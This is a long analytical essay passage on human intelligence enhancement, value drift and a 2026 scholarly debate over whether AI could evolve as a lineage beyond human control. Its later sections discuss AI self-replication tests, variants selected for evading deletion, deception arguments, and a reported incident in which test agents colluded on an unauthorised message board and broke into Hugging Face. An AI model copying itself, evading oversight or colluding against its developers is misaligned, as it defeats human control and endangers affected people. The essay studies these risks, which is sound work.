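Bostrom himself takes seriously what could go wrong with a singleton. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to something better abroad. None of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent society outside it. A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving many different societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

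The attempt to create a singleton could also start a war if one nation used force against others that were still powerful. Once established, a singleton might last forever. Bostrom mentions surveillance, lie detection and mind control as technologies that could prevent any challenge from within, and his 2004 essay warns that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. But he treated the question of which policies make sense now as separate from whether a singleton would eventually prove necessary. Human emulations are probably decades away, and a world government created now to control them would bring the risk of permanent tyranny long before any copies existed.

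## Enhancing human intelligence first, and whether values would survive

Bostrom feared that competition would gradually strip human values from minds that began with them. Some AI researchers nevertheless see enhancement as a way to protect those values. They want to make some people far more intelligent before anyone builds a superhuman AI, so that those people can work out how to build one safely. The plan assumes that these people would start with human values, which an AI might not have, and would keep them after enhancement.

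### The enhance-first proposal

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, presents human enhancement as the most promising of several alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares think the unsolved problem of alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended, has a solution. But they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell understanding something from merely feeling that they understood it. They argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer.

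Advocates of enhancing human intelligence first hope that people slightly smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Such people would come "pre-aligned", because the most intelligent humans have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They would also have the same emotions and brain structure as other people, whereas an AI trained to sound human would not.

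For the plan to work, the AI companies would first have to shut down, and the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. The researchers should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably worry about a power grab.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has developed the idea furthest. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote changes to heredity, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he proposes creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 780 billion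 would reach that level, and the chance that anyone ever has would be about one in seven. No test can measure such a score. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that germline engineering would add at least 50 points, about half the 105 that a child of average parents would need.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reassurance about "modestly smarter humans" therefore doesn't apply to the people Benson-Tilsen hopes to create. Existing geniuses provide some evidence about someone a little more intelligent than von Neumann, but much less about someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

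### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, gives his reasons for optimism in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One is the reversal test, from a 2006 paper by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this is not a proof.

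He also argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people do good more than harm, especially when they get only one attempt and cannot learn from failure. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to gamble on AI. And if everyone could have the enhancement, the majority would become better at restraining the reckless few.

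In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists ways that enhancing human intelligence first could backfire, though he does not believe all of them. One is that enhancement might speed up alignment research less than the dangerous work of making AI more capable. That work offers plenty of experiments, lets many people work in parallel and pays well. Alignment research offers fewer useful experiments, each step depends more on the last, and it relies more on patience and judgement, which IQ measures poorly.

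Enhancement might not help even if it sped up alignment research as much as the development of dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI were twenty years away and a solution to alignment forty. If enhancement doubled the pace of both, they would be ten and twenty years away, so dangerous AI would still come first, and sooner than before. Alignment research would need to speed up more than twice as much as work on dangerous AI to overtake it. This is a strong reason for the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares demand, but some AI research needs only ideas and ordinary computers, and enhanced people might continue it where inspectors could not find them.

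One reader of the post estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and objected that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Others pointed out that the global average is below 100, and revised estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. The objection still holds, because even a million is far more people than the field employs. Benson-Tilsen had argued in his first post that if society directs clever people into dangerous work, fixing society is a hard problem that also needs more intelligence. That may be true, but it makes his proposal hard to test, since he could count almost any failure of intelligent people as a reason to create more of them.

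He also offers an answer to his own reversal test. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in intelligence might do harm even if higher intelligence would eventually be better.

### Side effects of changing the brain

An embryo has no values to preserve, so for a child enhanced before birth, the question is whether they would grow up with recognisably human motives. Supporters can reply that genetic methods use variants that many healthy people already have. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation would be much riskier, partly because deep brain regions that carry many of our values vary more in physiology than the cortex and would be harder to model. Builders would have to fill the gaps in their models with whatever seemed to work.

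This is a good reply for small genetic changes. But a person seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would carry a combination of variants that probably nobody has had before, and variants that are harmless in ordinary combinations might be harmful in this one.

For adults, the nearest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to deliver electrical pulses. Doctors use it mainly to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some patients became hypersexual and others apathetic.

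Researchers disagree about how often personality changes after deep brain stimulation, and why. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the many ethical papers on personality change. They called the debate a speculative bubble and asked for better research. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might still not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality, and so can the drugs for it, which patients often reduce after surgery. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) list the lack of randomised trials among the general weaknesses of the evidence.

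The results also depend on who judges. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes 49 patients who named the characteristics they most feared losing. They and their care partners rated how strongly the patients showed those characteristics, and the ratings rose after surgery. A 2023 study, *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, used a questionnaire on apathy, disinhibition and planning. Patients and carers gave similar answers before the operation, but afterwards the carers reported a clear deterioration and the patients did not. The carers' total was 11.7, compared with 3.7 for the patients.

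Some changes are welcome. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study that interviewed 11 patients and their carers before surgery and nine months later. Some felt that treatment had restored the person they knew before the illness. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change in how patients think and behave may be part of their recovery.

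All these patients were ill, the samples were small, and nobody was trying to make them more intelligent. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a radically enhanced person would keep their values. The disagreement between patients and families does suggest the precaution of asking other people whether someone has changed, rather than relying on the person's own report.

### Gandhi and the pill

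Adults who could edit their motives might also change them on purpose, though Yudkowsky has argued that they would mostly refuse. In his example, Gandhi would turn down a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings and he does not want them now. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has, and by that standard most changes look bad. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would protect their goals for the same reason.

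If this is right, intelligence should make values more stable, because a more intelligent person could better predict what each change would do. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people can observe their own motives directly, while an AI laboratory has to infer a model's motives from outside. The post also acknowledges that most people are bad at introspection, and mentions a patient who neglected her obligations so she could keep pressing a button that stimulated a pleasurable circuit in her brain.

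Gandhi would easily refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, but a smaller change is harder to refuse. In a 2012 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering him a million dollars to take a pill that reduced his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He might accept and give the money to good causes, but he would then find the next pill easier to take. Kaj Sotala describes a more ordinary case in *Technology will destroy human nature*. Someone having a bad day edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so they edit it again.

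Suppose each edit weakened a person's original concerns by 5 per cent, and they judged each one only by their current feelings. After n edits the remaining strength would be

0.95^n.

If each edit removed 5 per cent of what remained of a person's original values, less than half would remain after 14 edits and less than a tenth after 45, although no single edit would look large. A rule that compared the result of every edit with the person's original values could stop this. If it allowed a total loss of 10 per cent, it would permit two edits and forbid the third.

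Someone independent would have to enforce the rule, because the edited person might no longer see its point. A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests leaving an earlier version of the mind in place with the power to undo changes, much as Bostrom's upload might appoint an unaltered copy. That works for software, but nobody can restore a living brain from a backup. Friends or trustees could object to an edit beforehand if they understood what it would do.

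The argument also assumes that people can tell which changes threaten their values. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a treatment sold to improve memory might unintentionally alter someone's motives. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that nobody knows how to raise an AI's intelligence while keeping its preferences fixed, and that the same problem remains for humans.

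### Enhancing kindness as well

The philosopher David Pearce hopes many people would accept a pill that made them gentler, as Gandhi presumably would have. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) argues that the greatest danger lies in leaving human nature as it is, because evolution made people prone to violence and they now have weapons of mass destruction. Pearce considers the drug MDMA, which makes users feel affectionate but wears off and may be toxic. He also considers raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, but warns that this might leave people open to exploitation and strengthen loyalty to their own group at the expense of outsiders.

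Pearce prefers a general form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which seeing someone else in pain can make the observer feel a similar pain. He argues that a mind that fully represented the feelings of others could not wantonly hurt them, and that failing to represent those feelings is partly an intellectual failure. On this view, a complete superintelligence would be benevolent, while a person who merely scored well on IQ tests might not be.

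But empathy can also lead people to avoid those who suffer, and it does not determine how they should respond to suffering. Pearce himself doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" on Earth, and imagines it rearranging a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel". Anyone who wants to remain human has reason to fear that kind of benevolence. Much wider empathy would itself be a large change in human values, even if an improvement.

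The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more cautious. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good, so making people more intelligent is dangerous while some of them are malicious. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly germ if they could, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in 10,000 had the ability, and ability were unrelated to malice, about one of those 8,000 could do it. If enhancement gave the ability to one person in a hundred, about 80 could.

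Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry because he thinks good outcomes need the extra intelligence more. Both effects could be real. Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger where a single attacker can do irreparable damage before anyone responds, and Benson-Tilsen's is stronger where defenders have time to prepare.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that biomedical research should also look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because those who needed it most would be least likely to choose it. The Gandhi argument also implies that such people would refuse it, since a cruel man would judge a pill for kindness by his cruel goals.

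The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that people deserve no credit for good behaviour if they cannot behave badly, and that better reasoning is the proper route to better morals. Persson and Savulescu replied that a decent person who could never bring herself to commit murder is no less free as a result. They seem right about mild changes in character, but Harris's worry is serious if the state decides which motives to strengthen, because it might treat obedience as a virtue.

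There is also no effective treatment to impose. An early experiment suggested that oxytocin made people more trusting, but a 2020 replication with 677 men found no overall effect.

### Thinking for longer

Enhanced people might change their values just by thinking about them more, even if their minds stayed sound and they edited nothing. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals might produce a future with almost no value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) whether the same is true of small differences in values between humans.

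Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future include one in which everybody repeats a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith has friends who would find that acceptable. He also compares utilitarians who want to maximise happiness with those who want to minimise suffering. Both groups agree about curing headaches, but the second might consider an empty universe ideal. A small difference in principle could therefore lead to vastly different futures once somebody had the power to act on it fully.

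How bad this would be depends on how far two people's judgements agree about unfamiliar options. Imagine that both rate a vast number of possible futures on a standard scale, their ratings follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If one person chooses the future that she rates highest, the other's expected rating is

0.9 × her rating.

That would be a mild disappointment. But if their ratings agree only about familiar futures and are unrelated elsewhere, an extreme choice would on average be no better for the second person than a random one. Carlsmith does not claim to know which case is closer to the truth, and says a proper argument for fragility would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

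Evolutionary debunking arguments could lead enhanced people to reject much of ordinary morality. These arguments start from the idea that natural selection gave people moral beliefs that helped them reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that these arguments imply that human values should be drastically revised. A very intelligent person who accepted one might conclude, for example, that special loyalty to family or species is unjustified.

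The best reply to the worry that values would not survive enhancement is that changing one's mind for good reasons is learning, not value drift. Someone who agrees in advance to follow the arguments accepts that the conclusions may surprise them. Enhanced people might also converge on similar values, since they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. But Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even if enhanced people agreed, everyone else would have to live with conclusions they had not reached and perhaps could not understand.

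Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a far better future than a machine that cared only about paperclips. But he thinks it is a mistake to focus on what each person would do as an all-powerful dictator. People with different values already live together, partly because none of them has that much power. A balance of power would not be enough to protect ordinary people if everyone who held power were indifferent to them, so some people who care about them would need enough power to protect them.

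A reader of the essay replied that adding powerful beings with different values is not always a loss. If it were, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, but he doubted that his life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. He made an exception for newcomers who were warlike or formed a natural coalition against everyone else.

### New company and new power

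The first enhanced people might form such a coalition even if nobody had altered their motives. Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early cohort would become a close community whose members made the same mistakes and checked each other less. Their parents might be unusually willing to break rules, since they would have ignored the reasons for caution. If other people persecuted the children, they might grow up hostile or selfish. Teachers and parents might also struggle to pass on values to children who understood far more than they did, or to notice when the children lied.

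Bernal expected something similar of scientists, who would come to identify with science more than with the rest of humanity. His scientists needed recruits from the general population, and Benson-Tilsen likewise relies on openness to prevent a separate caste. He assumes enhancement would be available to everyone, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unjust and largely unworkable. Enhanced people would then belong to many families, countries and professions.

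Yudkowsky and Soares instead mention "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", which would need careful selection and supervision. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing adults with long records of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing several people together so that no one person is far more capable than everyone else. A record of good behaviour is some evidence of character, but most candidates would have built theirs while other people could still dismiss, sue or outvote them, so it may not predict how they would behave without those checks.

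Open access avoids choosing a ruling group, but it gives up control over the motives of those who become more intelligent. It might not prevent an elite at first, because some families would get the technique years before others. Whichever approach a government chose, the first cohort would need ordinary friends and colleagues, and institutions that could refuse their requests.

### Keeping agreements without sharing values

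Unenhanced people might need reliability from their successors more than complete agreement. A vegetarian and a butcher can be good neighbours for decades, while two people with identical tastes may fight over the last house for sale. The reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who suggested keeping an earlier version of the mind also proposed looking for candidates who had kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. The reader feared that general kindness could turn into a philosophy of replacing existing people with happier ones, which a specific promise to protect existing people would forbid.

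Intelligence seems to help people cooperate when both sides benefit. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave volunteers a reasoning test and, without explaining why, put higher and lower scorers in separate groups. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 48 units, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12.

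After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a player could expect three more on average. Defecting against a cooperator gained 2 units at once. If it ended cooperation, the expected loss was

3 × (48 − 25) = 69 units.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects. When the chance of another round was lower, the difference between the groups disappeared, which suggests that the more intelligent players were responding to incentives rather than simply being kinder.

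In a later experiment, the same researchers mixed the two groups. The lower scorers earned more than they had among themselves, and the higher scorers earned less, though they lost less than the lower scorers gained. The higher scorers also became less forgiving when they played with people who made more mistakes.

These were small-stakes games among people within the normal range of intelligence, and each player could punish the other by defecting. They cannot show how someone with an IQ of 205 would treat people who could not retaliate. If defecting had no later consequences for that person, then by the same calculation they would gain most by taking the extra 2 units every time. The others would then depend on that person keeping promises, which is the trait the reader wanted to select for, but the experiment did not measure it.

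## AI systems as a separate evolving lineage

Unlike enhanced people, who would still have human parents and grow up among other people, AI models have no human ancestors. In 2026, scholars debated in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) whether AI could become a separate line of descent. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI could soon evolve in Darwin's sense and escape human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that people are breeding AI much as they bred dogs, and that the danger is further off.

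### Competition and selfishness

Both sides address *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expected companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, since those that held back would lose to their rivals. He also expected deception and power-seeking to spread, because the winning agents would tend to have these traits.

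Evolution sometimes favours helpfulness. Animals help relatives, which share their genes, and may help others that can help them in return. Hendrycks thought these conditions were unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpassed people in every kind of thinking.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether a breeder or the environment does the selecting. But the prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, in which the survivors are the variants that are best at surviving. Breeders have foresight, and they kill aggressive dogs or stop them from having puppies, so meekness spreads. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to weed out deceptive or domineering systems in the same way.

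This is a good objection to Hendrycks's inference, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that some breeders have wanted vicious dogs. An army might similarly breed AI for killing. Competition can also produce results that no single company intended. Boudry and Friederich counter that competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But a bombed airliner is widely reported, whereas a company's customers may never learn that its AI misled them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well.

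### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and describe two ways this could happen.

In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants get copied. Researchers already improve prompts, the written instructions given to a model, this way. They generate many versions, test each one, keep the best and vary those again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes a more ambitious case, AutoML-Zero, in which short programs evolved from basic mathematical operations until they contained core machine learning ideas that people had already discovered.

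In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and whatever persists and spreads becomes common. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some became parasites, skipping the demanding steps in copying by using a neighbouring program's code. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

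Tierra is good evidence that copying and competition can produce selfish behaviour without any intelligence. It is weaker evidence about how today's AI systems might start copying themselves and competing, because Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself and put it in a world designed for copying.

### Inheriting what a parent learned

Copies of an AI model, like copies of an emulation, start with everything the original has learned. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Müller and his co-authors expect it to make AI evolve much faster than organisms do.

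AI lineages could also borrow whole components. Developers can store a skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits onto a larger model, and share it separately. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary by the biologist Rob Brooks, compares this to how bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated strains. According to the April paper, a language model might go further by predicting which function would help it survive and then finding code that provides it.

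Boudry and Friederich draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They think natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages and descent no longer forms a simple branching tree. AI may also change through complete redesigns, whereas typical Darwinian evolution proceeds by small steps. They may be right that this makes AI a less typical case of evolution, but that gives little reassurance, because bacteria swap genes constantly and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

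### Whether intelligence is the threshold that matters

Many discussions of AI risk focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI would match people at all mental tasks. The April paper calls this threshold arbitrary and suggests it may matter more when AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity without help.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies. The virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria did even more damage when they began to release oxygen, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. The release argues that an AI lineage that copied itself efficiently would likewise end up using resources that people need, whether or not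 it could pass an intelligence test.

They nevertheless think breeding AI for intelligence makes matters worse. Farmers have bred cows for milk and wheat for larger grains, and neither trait helps the cow or the wheat escape. AI developers select for mental ability, which is what lets people control other species.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But his paper with Friederich gives a reason to doubt the chess comparison. A chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world, and Boudry and Friederich expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems that do. More intelligence might not make such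 a system want to escape, but it could make the system much better at escaping if it wanted to for some other reason.

### How perfect control would have to be

Above all, the three authors want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which they say must be "absolute and complete". They would require human approval before an AI system could deploy or host itself, and would treat adapters and merged models as genetic material that needs inspection. They argue that any weaker control selects for variants that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

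Suppose that self-copying programs had escaped, and that one in 10,000 had a change that helped it hide. Every week, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only 90 per cent of the better hidden ones. Each clean-up then multiplies the odds in favour of the hidden type by

0.10 / 0.01 = 10.

After four weeks, about half of the remaining programs would be of the hidden type, and after six they would outnumber the others by a hundred to one.

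The defenders could still win. If each survivor became five programs before the next clean-up, the hidden type would halve every week, because only a tenth of its members survive each clean-up. If each survivor became twenty, the hidden type would double every week while the ordinary type died out. The defenders therefore need to delete the best-hidden type faster than it can replace itself, which is demanding but doesn't require them to catch every program. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Speed would matter, because every extra week would give the programs another chance to produce something harder to find.

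Boudry accepts that a clean-up would select for AI systems that evade it, and he thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose at some point. He expects the result to resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. People would have obedient AI systems to help them hunt the escaped ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

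A parasite that kills its host usually loses its home, so its dependence limits the damage it does. Escaped AI would have a similar reason to leave people alive, but only while it needed them to run power stations and make chips. Mathematical models of coexistence are attempts to describe this dependence. Without it, the AI would be more like a competitor, and Boudry notes that humans wiped out several species of large animals they competed with. But he thinks escaped AI would face stiffer opposition than humans did, because it would also have to compete with obedient AI.

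### Domesticated or feral

Boudry criticized the April paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July. He argues that the paper exaggerates how close AI has come to uncontrolled evolution. He defines animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction, and as feral once they start choosing their own mates. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to copy, change or discard.

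Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that domestic species have come from a wider range of relationships than human control alone, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so by Boudry's definition they are only partly domesticated. Still, whether or not we call it domestication, it is useful to ask who controls the reproduction of AI systems, because whoever has that control decides which traits spread.

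Müller and his co-authors objected that nobody has central control over AI. Anyone can copy and change an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for attacks that get past filters. They think this looks more like natural selection in an ecosystem than like a farmer breeding livestock.

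Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of people with different tastes bred different kinds of dog, so a variety of AI breeders makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. If criminals breed AI to cheat people, the harm comes from what the criminals want, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from what tobacco companies want.

He is right that a fraudster's chatbot remains part of a lineage that people control. But his argument is weaker if somebody breeds AI to copy itself and avoid deletion. Its ancestors would be domesticated in his sense until its release, and it would then have the traits a feral population needs. One reader of his essay observes that feral dogs keep many domestic traits and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI might stay obedient too, but perhaps not for long. As with Bostrom's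 uploads, disobedient variants could take over within a few years if they had even a slight advantage in copying.

### What testing can miss

The original authors answered in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue first that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare disaster. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

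(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails in about 3/n of its uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing n tests without a failure. So a system that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure might still fail once in about 3,300 uses, or about 300 times a day in a product used a million times daily. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Selective breeding still carried risks, and he and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But a poisonous potato harms the people who eat it before farmers notice, while a company can run the same faulty model for millions of people at once.

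The authors also argue that AI which deceives people gains influence over them, and could use it to acquire more abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry and Friederich had already called this kind of argument nearly circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims from its developers only if it already had such aims. Boudry adds that language models merely imitate deceptive people in their training data. He says that deception in biology serves genes whose future numbers depend on it, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

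That reply leaves out how companies make the next model. If users rate a model's flattering but false answers highly, and the company trains on those ratings, then misleading people has affected later models. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. Boudry could fairly respond that developers also retrain models when they notice deception, so the outcome depends on how much of it they notice.

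The two sides differ most over what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. They go further, saying that society must act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what is lost by giving up a technology, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so in practice they disagree mostly about how urgent and broad the restrictions should be.

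### Today's systems, condition by condition

Developers usually copy a model's weights, but they also copy prompts, adapters, stored memories and the software tools that an agent uses. People start nearly all of this copying, either directly or through programs that add servers when demand rises. Running a model on another thousand servers produces a thousand identical copies, with no variation among them for selection to act on.

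Computers copy files almost perfectly, so variation comes mainly from training, new prompts and merging. Some of this variation no longer needs a human designer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, a language model rewrites the code of a software agent taken from an archive, and the new version then takes programming tests. Agents that do well can become parents of further versions. The April paper presents this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people chose the tests. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) likewise evolved prompts in an experiment that researchers had set up.

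The model families that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face suggest that inheritance is strong when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. It is less direct between a company's major releases. Staff at OpenAI made both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and much of what passed from one to the other was in their methods, data and software. Agents often lose what they learn during a job when it ends, although this is changing. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS by Rana and Singh (2026), describes an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

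Humans still do most of the selecting. Developers decide what to release, customers decide what to buy, and hobbyists decide which open-weight models to build on. That control would weaken if AI systems increasingly graded other AI systems and people approved the results without understanding them.

Controlling copies might not always be enough to stop AI systems from evolving. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. A set of long-running agents might change in this way, without breaking a rule against unauthorised copying, if the ones that altered themselves successfully kept going and the others shut down.

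### What AI can do towards copying itself

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on the component tasks of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The models were tested on each task separately in controlled settings, and the institute cautioned that they would be unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions.

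Arithmetic supports the caution. If copying took four steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. Real companies also check payments and notice intruders. But a program that can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate, and models have improved since the institute ran its tests.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which language models exploited weaknesses in a computer to make unauthorised copies. According to The Brighter Side of News, they had written in their April paper that known agents could not fully replicate. The two claims are compatible if full replication means more than copying files to another machine. To found a lineage, a copy would also have to stay running, get its own resources and make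 further copies. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

### Why a mass break-in was not evolution

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One of Boudry's readers took the incident as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

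The attack showed that agents could act together against their developer's wishes, which is dangerous in itself. It would count as natural selection among agents only if those that were better at breaking in had left more successors, and the successors had inherited what made them better. But the agents were part of a test that OpenAI had set up, and METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

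The message board is closer to evolution than the break-in is. If agents copied useful tactics from one another and ignored the rest, those tactics would have spread by a kind of cultural selection, even though the agents did not reproduce. That process would end with the test unless later agents could read the messages or a developer trained a new model on them.

### Signs that control is slipping

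Rana and Singh think regulators should ask how capable an AI system is and also whether it can become a lineage. They list five properties to check, and the table shows what a loss of control might look like for each.

| Property | The usual situation now | A sign of slipping control |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | People or their software start each copy | Copies start further copies on computers whose owners did not agree |
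| Inheritance | Developers decide which changes to keep | An agent's own changes reappear in its successors without approval |
| Variation | Developers can say where a version came from | Investigators find related versions that no developer made |
| Selection | Tests, sales and downloads decide what spreads | Versions spread because they avoid deletion, although nobody wants them |
| Access to resources | The developer or customer pays for computing | Agents obtain money or computing power and spend it on more copies |

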